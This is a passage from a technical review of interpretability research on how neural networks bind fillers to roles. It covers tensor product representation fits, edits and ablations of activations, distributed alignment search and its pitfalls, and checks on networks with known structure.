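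| Network and task | Unseen pairs | Baseline | Without penalty | With best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters: MLP, all three tasks | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Letters: GRU, copying | 2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Letters: GRU, reversing | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Letters: GRU, interleaving | 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Letters: bottleneck transformer, copying | 2 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Letters: bottleneck transformer, reversing | 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
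| Letters: bottleneck transformer, interleaving | 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Letters: standard transformer, all three tasks | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full stops: Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Full stops: Llama-3.1 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS: arithmetic | 2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| GPT-OSS: syllogisms | 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS: computer programs | 2 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
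| GPT-OSS: three sentence tasks | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A GRU is a type of recurrent network. A bottleneck transformer must compress the whole list into one vector, whereas a standard transformer keeps one vector per letter. Interleaving means taking letters alternately from the start and the end of the list.

Tuning λ does not undermine the result. A single number cannot specify the vector for C in third place, and if the pair vectors were unrelated, no value of λ would make them predictable. Tuning is least of a concern in the full-stop experiments, because McCoy and colleagues tuned λ on one layer of each of three models, then used the same value for all seven models and for the sentences without tuning it again.

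In the column without the penalty, however, the formula scored zero on the full-stop vectors once all the pairs were new. McCoy and colleagues also fitted DISCOVER to full-stop vectors without withholding any pairs. Those fits were good, but they had no penalty either, so they may have come from formulas that in effect just listed pairs. They were compatible with systematic binding, but only the test on unseen pairs gave evidence for it.

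### Where the formula succeeded and failed

With larger numbers of unseen pairs, DISCOVER's average score on the final test pairs was well above the baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of letter network and task. Scores for some combinations stayed close to perfect however many pairs were unseen, while others varied widely between the ten repeat runs. For the full-stop vectors, the formula clearly beat the baseline in the middle layer of all seven language models, for both lists and sentences. It sometimes did no better than the baseline in the first layer, where little information from the rest of the sentence can have reached the full stop.

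The exception among the letter networks was the standard transformer trained on interleaving. It scored 1.00 on the tuning pairs with B and E but did not clearly beat the baseline on A, C, D and F. So the outcome can depend on which pairs the analyst withholds. Repeating the test with each letter withheld from each place in turn would show how often this happens.

The other failure was arithmetic in GPT-OSS, and it was worse than the baseline suggests. In 3 × 4 + 5, the first two numbers can be swapped without changing the answer. If all pairs of positions are equally common among the problems with two unseen digits, placing those two digits in random order gives the right answer two times in three, compared with DISCOVER's 0.43. One possible reason for the failure is that there are only ten digits. McCoy and colleagues withheld three from each position, which left seven for learning how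 that position encodes its fillers. Seven are enough only if the digits' vectors vary along no more than seven directions. Withholding one digit per position would separate this explanation from the more interesting one, that GPT-OSS does not encode numbers in the way the formula assumes.

Some of these successes are weaker evidence of binding than others. In a standard transformer, the vector for one letter needs to encode only that letter and its position, which a plain sum of a letter vector and a position vector can do. Such a sum also extends to unseen pairs, and DISCOVER's formula is flexible enough to imitate it, so success there counts against an atomic code but doesn't show that the network uses binding. The GPT-OSS result is open to a similar doubt. DISCOVER puts its vector for each word back at that word's own position in the sequence, and the model's attention accounts for position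 on its own, so a formula that got an unseen noun's identity right but its role wrong might still produce the right sentence.

A single vector that holds several items offers no such help. A plain sum would not record which letter goes where, and with an atomic code the known pairs would not help predict the new ones. The GRUs, the bottleneck transformers and the full-stop vectors all have to bind fillers to roles within a single vector, and DISCOVER predicted their unseen pairs well. With all five nouns of a list in new positions, it reached 86–90% on the tuning pairs, against less than 1% by elimination. There was not much room to do better, since in a separate experiment with three to five nouns the period-unpacking models typically recovered a little over 85% of lists from the language models' own vectors. These results are the best evidence in the paper that trained networks combine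 fillers with roles systematically.

### Systematic vectors, unsystematic behaviour

A network that encodes fillers and roles this way ought to handle new combinations, but for decades researchers have found that networks often don't. Vankov and Bowers (2019), in *Training Neural Networks to Encode Symbols Enables Combinatorial Generalization*, describe an early case. In 2006 Botvinick and Plaut presented a recurrent network that could repeat letter sequences that were not in its training data, but that data included every letter in every position. When Bowers and colleagues withheld some letters from some positions during training, the network did poorly on those combinations. Botvinick and Plaut replied that people might also fail under the same conditions.

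Later tests gave similar results. In SCAN (Lake and Baroni, 2018), networks turn commands into sequences of actions. Networks that had learned *run*, and had learned *left* only in other commands, could not combine the two. In COGS (Kim and Linzen, 2020), networks translate English sentences into formal statements of their meaning. Networks trained on *hedgehog* only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object.

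Those were small networks that learned the tasks from scratch. Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern networks show the kind of flexible combination that people once took as evidence for symbols in the mind. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) is more cautious, noting that T5, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, did substantially better on such tests than standard architectures but still fell short of a perfect score.

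Claims of success also need to be checked for test combinations the network had seen in training. In one experiment, Lake and Baroni trained a network on 100,000 small puzzles, each with its own invented words for colours and operations, and tested it on new puzzles. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) compares the training and test puzzles, ignoring which word stands for what. Of the 200 test puzzles, 179 used a combination of grammar rules that had already appeared in training, and only 21 required a new one.

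McCoy and colleagues propose that a network might develop systematic vectors only for the combinations in its training data. Their illustration is word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns one vector for each word. Its creators reported that the vector for *king*, minus *man*, plus *woman*, comes out close to *queen*, though later researchers have questioned this. Word2vec is a lookup table, and the four vectors line up because the words occur in related contexts, not because anything in the design ties them together. If *queen* had never appeared in the training text, its vector would have stayed at its starting value, because word2vec has no way to move it to the position implied by the other three.

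This would reconcile the two sets of findings. DISCOVER infers an unseen pair's position from the pattern of the other pairs, while the network may have learned each pair's vector by training on that pair. However, the comparison with word2vec is loose, as McCoy and colleagues recognise. Most of these networks use the same starting vector for *hedgehog* in every position, so they do not have to learn a separate one for each. The decoder might also have caused the failure, because it was never trained to produce *hedgehog* as an object.

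Vankov and Bowers offer some indirect evidence. They trained standard networks on memory and visual reasoning tasks to produce an explicit symbolic description of each problem alongside the ordinary answer. The networks then handled new combinations in both outputs, which shows that standard architectures can learn to generalise in this way. Networks trained to give only the ordinary answer failed on new combinations.

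An experiment with the letter networks could show whether the fault lies in the encoder or the decoder. One would train a network to reverse lists that never have C in third place, fit DISCOVER to its encodings, and then test the network on a list with C in third place. If the decoder fails on the network's own vector but succeeds on the one the formula predicts, the encoder has a systematic code that it does not extend to new pairs, as the word2vec account suggests. If the two vectors agree and the decoder fails on both, the encoder has extended its code to the new pair, but the decoder has not learned to decode the result.

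## Editing and removing parts of a representation

Even when a formula predicts a network's vectors well, including those for unseen pairs, the network may not use each pair separately. To test whether it does, researchers change one part of a vector and run the rest of the network on the result. Ablation means removing or neutralising the part to see what the network can't do without it. In a directed edit, researchers replace the part with something specific and predict beforehand what the network should output.

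### Why an edit is harder to pass

Suppose a network reverses QMZ into ZMQ, and an analyst removes the part of its vector that is supposed to represent Z in third place. If the output goes wrong, that part evidently mattered, but almost any damage would have made the output wrong, so the result fits many accounts of what the part does. If the analyst replaces Z with U instead, the output should be UMQ if the account is right. Random damage would hardly ever produce that string, because there are 17,576 possible strings of three letters.

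Ablations can also push activations outside their normal range. If a neuron's output always lies between 5 and 6, setting it to zero is a bigger change than any input could cause, and later layers may fail just because they have never received such a value. This problem may have affected the GPT-2 test in which Knittel and colleagues forced one neuron to zero. A gentler ablation replaces the neuron's output with its average output, or with its output on some other input.

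Whether the account predicts a specific output after a role-filler pair is removed depends on the roles. With left-to-right roles, subtracting Z₃ from the encoding of QMZ leaves Q₁ + M₂ + *b*, which is the encoding of QM. The network should therefore output MQ, and this prediction is as specific as the prediction for an edit. With bidirectional roles, Q is still encoded as "first of three" after the subtraction, although the list has no third letter. No real list has that encoding, so the account doesn't predict any particular output.

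### Constituent surgery

Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, introduced a directed edit for TPRs called constituent surgery. McCoy and colleagues write it as an equation:

target(Q, M, Z) − TPR(3rd:Z) + TPR(3rd:U) = target(Q, M, U)

Here target(Q, M, Z) is the network's own vector for the list QMZ, and TPR(3rd:Z) is the fitted formula's vector for Z in third place. The experimenter feeds the left-hand side to the rest of the network and checks whether the network behaves as if the list had been QMU. The edit changes every number in the vector by a precise amount, so the experimenter doesn't have to assume that any particular neuron stores the third letter.

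With the vectors for cats and dogs from the start of the report, the TPR for "cats chase dogs" has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Suppose a trained network's version differs slightly, with rows (1.1, 0.9) and (1, −1), and we want to change the subject to *dogs*.

| Step | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| The network's vector | (1.1, 0.9) | (1, −1) |
| Subtract *cats* ⊗ *subject* | (0.1, −0.1) | (1, −1) |
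| Add *dogs* ⊗ *subject* | (0.1, −0.1) | (2, 0) |

Unbinding the subject now gives (0, 1), which is *dogs*. Unbinding the object gives (0.1, 1), a slightly blurred *dogs*, just as it did before the edit. The network's deviation from the formula has survived. In general,

edited vector = fitted vector for QMU + whatever the formula missed in QMZ

So surgery can add less evidence than it seems to. If the fitted vectors already work as substitutes on nearly all new lists, and the formula misses little, the edit can hardly fail. Surgery is a real test when the formula misses enough to matter. For example, the missed part might contain a second record of Z that the network would keep using after the edit.

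### Edits to SCAN commands

Soulos and colleagues tried editing the internal representations of a GRU trained to turn SCAN commands into actions. The GRU encodes each command as a vector of 100 numbers and gets 98.5% of test commands right. Standard role schemes fitted these vectors badly. With neighbour roles, the decoder produced the right actions from 44% of the fitted vectors, and no other hand-written scheme reached 11%.

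Soulos and colleagues therefore trained a second network, ROLE, to assign a role to each word. It could use up to 50 roles and used 16. With these roles, the fitted vectors worked for 92% of commands, or 95% if a word could have a blend of roles. They studied ROLE's assignments and wrote 47 rules that reproduce them for 98.7% of SCAN's 20,910 commands.

One edit turns *jump opposite left* into *jump around left* by subtracting the fitted vector for *opposite* in its role and adding the one for *around*. The output should change from turning left twice and jumping once to repeating a left turn and a jump four times. Some edits also change the roles of other words. The word *opposite* has role 8 in *jump opposite left twice* but role 34 in *jump opposite left thrice*, so changing *twice* to *thrice* also requires moving *opposite* to its new role.

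In the workshop version of the paper, Soulos and colleagues applied random edits one after another and counted a series as correct only if the output was right at every step. Accuracy was 98.5% with no edits and stayed above 83% for any number of successive edits.

ROLE had a lot of freedom to fit the vectors because it chose the roles after seeing them. But its training only made the fitted vectors close to the network's own and didn't use the decoder's output, so the edits could still have failed. The experiment left out the most structural words, never swapping *and* with *after*, because that changes too many other roles. Soulos and colleagues suggest that role 30 marks a command with *and*, role 17 marks one with *after*, and the order in which the decoder carries out the two halves depends on which role is present. Changing *jump and walk* to *jump after walk* would test this directly,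 since it should reverse the order of the actions.

### Edits in larger networks

McCoy and colleagues ran 1,000 edits on each of their letter networks that store a whole list in one vector, and nearly all the edits succeeded. This is unsurprising because the fitted vectors for these networks already worked as substitutes at least 97% of the time on average.

They also edited the vectors that seven language models compute at a full stop, changing one word in a list of five or one noun in a two-clause sentence. The edits worked almost as often as recovering the words from unedited vectors did. However, separate models that unpack the full-stop vectors produced the words, so the result does not show whether the language models themselves use this structure.

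The experiments on GPT-OSS don't have this gap, because GPT-OSS itself produces the answer, but they take more work. McCoy and colleagues assume that each token's vector encodes that token and all the earlier ones, so to change *spy* to *astronaut* in "The spy helped the poet.", they have to edit the vectors at *spy*, *helped*, *the*, *poet* and the full stop. With 25 layers, that makes at least 125 vectors.

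They tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the average accuracy was 0.903. Their main examples fall into two groups:

| What changes | Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | A number: −2 + 3 × −4 becomes −2 + 8 × −4, so the answer goes from −14 to −34 | 0.978 |
| Filler | A letter in a program's list | 0.99 |
| Filler | How many times a program repeats a list | 1.00 |
| Filler | Which function a program calls | 0.95 |
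| Filler | Which list the function works on | 0.96 |
| Role | Two numbers in a sum swap places | 0.978 |
| Role | A letter moves from one list to another | 0.950 |
| Role | An adjective moves from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Role | A prepositional phrase moves from the object to the subject | 0.892 |
| Role | A relative clause moves from the object to the subject | 0.958 |

These ten results average about 0.96. If each counts as one kind, the other 21 kinds must average about 0.87. McCoy and colleagues take the shortfall from 1 as a sign that GPT-OSS is only approximately symbolic. Some of the shortfall may be ordinary mistakes, since GPT-OSS gets only 76% of the syllogisms right without any edits.

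The role edits are better evidence of structure than the filler edits. As with the unseen nouns, filler edits could succeed even if the vectors stored only the words, because attention tracks position. Moving *polite* from the tourists to the economists can't succeed that way. It also doesn't simply overwrite a position label that the designers built in. Some transformers add a vector for each position to the residual stream, but GPT-OSS supplies position only by rotating the queries and keys in attention, so if the stream contains information about position, the model learned to put it there.

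Moving a relative clause to a different noun can also change the verb form the output needs. The task is to put a past-tense sentence into the present tense, and most English past-tense verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects. When *who recommended the lawyer* moves from a singular noun to a plural one, *recommended* should become *recommend* rather than *recommends*. 96% of these edits produced exactly the right sentence.

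Because McCoy and colleagues edit every layer directly, the experiment doesn't show whether a change in one layer would carry through to the next. Editing a single layer and comparing the later vectors with the formula's predictions would test that.

### Local edits and misplaced edits

Two further comparisons are more informative than the averages, because a good fit does not guarantee their results.

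McCoy and colleagues repeated the edits but changed only the target token's own vectors, leaving its traces in later tokens unchanged. Filler edits still worked almost as well, but role edits became much less accurate. They conclude that GPT-OSS keeps a word's identity mostly at that word's own position and spreads information about structure over many tokens.

This is also why filler edits provide little evidence about binding in GPT-OSS. If changing one token's own vectors is enough, the edit is much like changing the word in the prompt. The failure of the local role edits is harder to interpret. Later layers may use structure in the other tokens, or the edited and unedited tokens may now carry conflicting information that the model can't resolve. Editing every token except the one concerned would help distinguish these explanations.

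The other comparison tests whether role edits work by changing sentence structure or merely word order. Consider two sentences:

- The dancer behind the *popular* tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the *popular* tutor behind the librarian.

In one sentence, the dancer is behind the tutor, and in the other, the tutor is behind the librarian. In both, an edit can move *popular* from the tutor to the librarian, which shifts it from fifth word to eighth. The two edits change word order in the same way but change structure differently. In the first sentence, *popular* moves out of a phrase attached to the subject and into the object. In the second, it moves from the object to a phrase attached to it. McCoy and colleagues applied each sentence's edit to the other sentence. If GPT-OSS encoded only word order, the edits would be interchangeable.

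They did this for two tasks, with prepositional phrases like these and with relative clauses, and with adjectives moving in both directions:

| Phrase | Direction of the adjective | Accuracy with the sentence's own edit | Accuracy with the other sentence's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | Either | 0.94–1.00 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Relative clause | Later in the sentence | 0.98–1.00 | 0.00–0.38 |
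| Relative clause | Earlier in the sentence | 0.98–1.00 | 0.07–0.61 |

The results rule out a code based on word order alone, but not one that depends partly on word order, since some of the borrowed edits for relative clauses worked about half the time. Each edit also changes the vectors of many tokens, and the change for each token depends on what kind of word it is. The seventh word is *recognizes* in one sentence and *behind* in the other, so a borrowed edit applies a change meant for a verb to a preposition. Some failures may come from this mismatch rather than from the role that *popular* has.

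For the full-stop vectors, by contrast, roles based on word order fitted much better than syntactic ones, even when the period-unpacking model had to produce a parse of the sentence. So the edits in GPT-OSS are evidence about how it represents the tokens of a sentence during these tasks, but the results may not apply to every vector in a language model.

### Distributed alignment search

Most interventions change a network's activations using its activations on other inputs. In activation patching, the experimenter copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. In steering, the experimenter adds a vector, often the average difference between the activations on two sets of inputs. In constituent surgery, the experimenter calculates the change from a formula instead. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a better-known method, copies activations from another run, as patching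 does, but uses training to find which part of them to copy.

In DAS, the analyst proposes an algorithm with named variables, such as "the third letter", and searches for the part of the activations that plays the role of each variable. DAS searches for a subspace rather than a set of neurons, as earlier methods did, because networks often spread information over overlapping directions (*Bucketing the Good Apples*, 2026). A subspace succeeds for the third letter if copying its contents from the run on VBU into the run on QMZ makes the network output UMQ. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the score, interchange intervention accuracy, as the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

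The original paper, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), uses gradient descent to find the subspace. On both of its tasks, the subspace did at least as well as the best set of neurons found by brute-force search, and in one case it scored 100%.

DAS also differs from surgery in its training objective. DAS adjusts the subspace until the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes. DISCOVER is fitted only to vectors, so a successful edit confirms a prediction it was not trained to satisfy. Testing DAS on new inputs rules out a subspace that works only on the training examples, but not one that works in general for the wrong reason.

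DISCOVER is designed to match the whole vector, so it may miss a small part that the network relies on heavily. DAS is more likely to find that part because it searches for whatever changes the output.

### When the right output comes from the wrong place

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how patching a subspace can change a network's output even though the network doesn't normally use that subspace. Suppose, for example, that an activation consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*. *x* is 1 for inputs about cats and −1 for inputs about dogs, but later layers ignore *x*. They do respond to *y*, which is 0 for every normal input. The network must therefore tell cats from dogs somewhere else.

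Now patch along the diagonal, the direction (1, 1), from a cat run into a dog run:

| | Along the diagonal | Across it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog run | (−½, −½) | (−½, ½) | (−1, 0) |
| Cat run | (½, ½) | (½, −½) | (1, 0) |
| Patched: cat along, dog across | (½, ½) | (−½, ½) | (0, 1) |

Patching along the diagonal changes *y* from 0 to 1, which no normal input does, and later layers respond to it. Patching *x* or *y* alone has no effect, because later layers don't use *x*, and *y* is 0 in both runs. An analyst who patched only along the diagonal would wrongly conclude that it stores the difference between cats and dogs. Makelov and colleagues call the route through *y* a dormant pathway, and say that the patch creates a variable instead of locating one. A search for directions that change the output could easily settle on one like this.

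Researchers dispute how far this undermines the method, and *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) answers the criticism at length. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) accepts that the problem exists but gives reasons why its own patching experiments should escape it, including that it patches the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, and that it chooses subspaces for being nearly independent of each other, not for their effect on the output. In the example, the parts along and across the diagonal are completely dependent. Each part of the cat vector occurs only with the other, so the patch creates a combination that never occurs naturally.

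Constituent surgery has a similar defence, because DISCOVER doesn't choose its vectors for their effect either. One can also check an edit directly, because the surgery equation predicts the edited vector as well as the output. This means running the network on QMU and measuring how far its real vector is from the edited one. If the two are close, the edit can't depend much on a dormant pathway. In the example with cats and dogs, by contrast, the patched vector (0, 1) is 1.4 away from the real cat vector, not much closer than the 2 that separates cat from dog. McCoy and colleagues' accuracies for their edits measure only the output, so reporting these distances as well would strengthen the case.

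### Removing the roles and keeping the words

All these edits exchange one arrangement for another. An ablation could target binding itself, by removing the information about which filler has which role while leaving the fillers in place. A GRU that reverses lists of six different letters would be a good subject, because it has to store the whole list in one vector. The procedure would be:

1. Fit DISCOVER to the network's vectors and average the role vectors for the six positions.
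2. For each letter in a list, subtract its fitted pair vector and add the same letter bound to the average role.
3. Run the decoder on the result.

With the vectors from the cats and dogs example, the average of *subject* (1, 1) and *object* (1, −1) is (1, 0). Binding both nouns to this average gives rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". Unbinding either role then returns (½, ½), an equal blend of *cats* and *dogs*, so the representation still contains both words but not which one is the subject.

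If the account is right, the GRU should now output the right letters in the wrong places. Nearly all the letters in the output should belong to the list, compared with about 23% for letters picked at random from the alphabet. Only about one in six should be in the right place, whether the decoder shuffles the letters or writes one of them six times.

The basic control is to add a random vector of the same length as the edit. This is a weak control because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to most of the directions that affect the decoder's output, so it may do little harm. A stricter control would keep the roles and bind each to an average letter. The output should then have the right number of letters, but the letters should be wrong. If removing the roles instead produces the opposite pattern of errors, general damage is unlikely to explain both results.

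The averaged vector might still be unlike any the decoder received in training. If the output is nonsense, the experiment can't distinguish a wrong account from a vector outside the normal range. If the output is still correct, the network must encode the order in a way that the formula missed.

None of the TPR and VSA studies covered so far appears to include this ablation. The closest experiments are edits that exchange roles, such as swapping two numbers in GPT-OSS, and interventions on binding identifiers, which belong to a rival account of how models link names to attributes.

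Averaging a letter's vectors over all six positions would blur its place even in an atomic code, so the ablation alone would not show that the network binds by multiplication. To distinguish the two, one could fit DISCOVER only on lists that don't have C in third place, then ablate the roles in lists that do. If the network's code is systematic, the formula's prediction for C would be accurate, and C would lose its place along with the other letters. If the code is atomic, the prediction would be wrong, and C would tend to stay in third place while the others moved.

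## Trying the tests on networks whose answer is known

Nobody knows in advance how GPT-OSS stores a sentence, so a high score on GPT-OSS cannot show that a test works. To check a test, researchers need networks whose structure they already know, including some that lack the structure the test is meant to detect. If those networks also score high, a high score on another network is only weak evidence that it has the structure.

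### Networks built with and without binding

McCoy and colleagues built two kinds of network to check DISCOVER. Both copy lists of letters and use a transformer decoder, but their encoders differ. One encoder computes a TPR, with random vectors for the fillers and roles. The other, the Atomic Pair Encoder, uses an atomic code, with an unrelated random vector for each filler-role pair. McCoy and colleagues trained only the decoders, because training the encoders might have pushed the atomic vectors into a regular pattern, as seems to happen in word2vec.

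In all ten runs of each kind, the TPR and atomic networks copied more than 99% of lists correctly, so nobody could tell from a network's behaviour which code it used. But when McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs when fitting DISCOVER, it predicted those pairs well for the TPR networks and failed completely for the atomic ones.

This is good evidence that the withheld-pair test can detect systematic binding, but it covers only two extremes, so it's still unclear how to interpret an intermediate score, such as DISCOVER's 0.43 on arithmetic in GPT-OSS. One could build encoders in which each pair's vector is a mixture, say 90% systematic and 10% random, then 80% and 20%, and so on. Testing them would show how quickly the score drops as the code becomes less systematic.

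The check also leaves out codes that are systematic without being TPRs. An encoder could feed the vectors for a letter and a role into a small MLP with random weights and use the output as the pair's vector. It would apply the same rule to every pair, but the rule wouldn't be multiplication, so DISCOVER might fail to predict unseen pairs. If so, DISCOVER's failure on a trained network would not show that the network's code is atomic.

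Another check uses tasks whose demands are known. McCoy and colleagues tested a bag-of-words role scheme, which gives every letter in a list the same role and so discards the order. As expected, it fitted poorly when networks copied, reversed or interleaved lists, because these tasks depend on order. The scheme fitted well when they trained networks to sort lists alphabetically, a task in which the order of the input doesn't matter.

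### Interpretable features in random transformers

An untrained network is a convenient test case because it cannot have learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used such networks to check sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers often take it as a good sign if a language model can describe what activates each direction.

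Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE used 32 directions at a time, from a dictionary with 64 times as many directions as the stream has numbers. They compared several versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either with or without the trained word embeddings;
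- a control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of a word's embedding every time the word occurs.

Llama 3.1 70B described each of 100 directions sampled from each SAE, based on texts that activated the direction. It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other texts had activated that direction. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in the smallest model. Earlier work on one-layer transformers and on chess had found clear differences between trained and random networks.

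The random models could score well because most of their directions responded to only one or a few words. Even with random weights, a transformer starts from the same vector each time a word occurs, so later activations still carry information about the word. A direction that responds only to *said* is easy to describe, even though the network has learned nothing about *said*. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each direction's activity spread over different words. This spread grew from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones.

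Heap and colleagues point out that the SAEs may have correctly described the simple processing that random networks do. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one therefore shows whether training produced a structure, not whether the structure is there.

### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

Interventions can give misleading results too. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map to match a network's activations to an algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, under a few further conditions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that would lead to it.

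The first of these conditions means that each activation vector uniquely identifies its input. A flexible enough map can therefore act as a lookup table from activation vectors to the values of the algorithm's variables. After the experimenter swaps a variable, the map can convert the result into a vector that makes the later layers give the output the algorithm requires. The network and the algorithm then agree perfectly, but only because the map performs the algorithm's computation.

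Researchers have to learn the map from examples, so the proof alone doesn't show that this will happen. The paper first tests it on a small MLP that receives two pairs of vectors and has to classify whether both pairs match or neither does, as opposed to only one. With a flexible map, an untrained MLP agreed with the algorithm on over 80% of swaps, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The second test uses Pythia models and prompts like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is *Juana*. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names would recur in their original order or in reverse. With nonlinear maps, untrained Pythia models of every size agreed with this algorithm on 100% of swaps. The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but under the most flexible map it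 matched the algorithm almost perfectly from the start. Scores from linear maps tracked the model's ability more closely.

These scores came from sentences outside the map's training data, but the names in those sentences had appeared in it. When the paper used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still worked perfectly and the linear map fairly well. New fillers thus exposed a problem that new sentences had not, much as new pairs exposed the atomic code in the networks of McCoy and colleagues.

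### What an affine map can and cannot hide

DISCOVER's map, *W* and *b*, is much less of a risk than a nonlinear alignment map. A nonlinear map takes the network's vector for a whole list and can treat each list as a separate case. *W* multiplies the sum of the list's role-filler pairs, so it transforms Q in first place the same way in every list that starts with Q. As long as lists share their roles, *W* can't make exceptions for particular lists.

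The withheld-pair test can distinguish a systematic code from an atomic one, but it cannot distinguish a learned code from one that the architecture supplies. The TPR encoders that McCoy and colleagues built by hand had no training, and DISCOVER correctly found binding in them. The plain MLP for letter lists also binds letters to positions even with random weights, at least before it sets negative numbers to zero. When one letter is withheld from a position, the other 25 are normally enough to determine how the MLP treats that position, and so to predict the missing letter there.

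McCoy and colleagues do not appear to have fitted DISCOVER to untrained copies of the networks they study, but their comparison of tasks partly makes up for this. Left-to-right roles generally fit the copying networks better than right-to-left roles do, while the opposite is true of the reversing networks. In the GRUs that reverse lists, right-to-left roles do nearly as well as bidirectional ones, and left-to-right roles do poorly. The copying and reversing networks have the same architecture and receive the same kind of lists, so training must at least influence which roles a network uses.

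The method also gives less favourable results for some trained networks. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), which introduced the method, found that TPRs closely approximate the vectors of recurrent networks trained to reproduce their input, but concluded that existing training tasks for sentence representations may not be enough to produce robust structure.

The letter networks would be easy to check directly. Researchers could freeze an encoder at its random starting weights, train a decoder to read lists from its vectors, and fit DISCOVER as usual. If the decoder could not learn the task, they could still compare how closely the formula matches vectors from the trained and untrained encoders.

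For language models, one could randomise everything except the word embeddings, as Heap and colleagues did. Before training, attention usually spreads almost evenly over the earlier words, so the vector at a full stop should contain a blend of those words with little information about their order. Bidirectional roles should then hardly improve on the bag-of-words scheme. If they improved on it as much as they do in the trained model, the fits to full-stop vectors would be weak evidence of what language models learn.

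### Many explanations of one small network

A test that correctly rejects networks without the structure may still accept several incompatible explanations of a network that has learned something. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Simpler logic gates can compute XOR in several ways, for example by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking separately whether each input is true while the other is false.

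They began with a common interpretability strategy, finding a part of the network that does the job alone and then working out what its neurons compute. They removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 subnetworks that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for consistent ways to label every neuron in each subnetwork as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 per subnetwork, or 45,543 in total.

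The number is large partly because a neuron's activations often fit more than one gate. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its output is 0 when both are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are true. The neuron is an OR if the analyst counts everything above 0.5 as true, and an AND if the cutoff is 1.5. Later neurons rule out some choices but leave many others.

Méloux and colleagues also tried the opposite strategy of starting with an algorithm, as distributed alignment search does. They tested two algorithms for XOR, and both matched the network perfectly under interventions. In total, they found 159 different perfect matches between the algorithms and groups of neurons.

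The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelling. A search in part of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s found 3,209 subnetworks that performed the task.

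These counts probably exaggerate the problem for TPRs. Many of the explanations place the same algorithm in different neurons, which is easy in a network with spare capacity. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues could also choose a separate cutoff for each neuron, whereas a TPR has to fit all lists with one formula.

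Still, TPRs have a version of the same problem, because more than one role scheme can fit. In GPT-OSS, roles based on word order fitted nearly as well as roles based on grammar, particularly in the sentence tasks, so the quality of the fit did little to show which kind of role the model uses. McCoy and colleagues got clearer evidence by taking edits from one sentence and applying them to another.

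### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition shows how people can agree on how a network represents numbers but disagree on how it adds them. In this task, sums wrap around as on a clock, so 7 + 11 makes 6. Small networks trained on it often represent numbers as points on a circle. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues described two algorithms that could use these points, the Clock and the Pizza.

On a twelve-hour clock, 2 is at 60° and 4 is at 120°. The Clock algorithm adds the angles, which gives 180°, the position of 6. The Pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points. Their midpoint is in the direction of 90°, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 7 and 11 is on the opposite side, at 270°. All three midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so later layers can learn that this one means 6.

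| Sum | Angles | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of midpoint | Pizza: distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 4 | 60°, 120° | 180° | 90° | 0.87 |
| 1 + 5 | 30°, 150° | 180° | 90° | 0.50 |
| 7 + 11 | 210°, 330° | 540°, the same as 180° | 270° | 0.50 |
| 0 + 6 | 0°, 180° | 180° | none | 0 |

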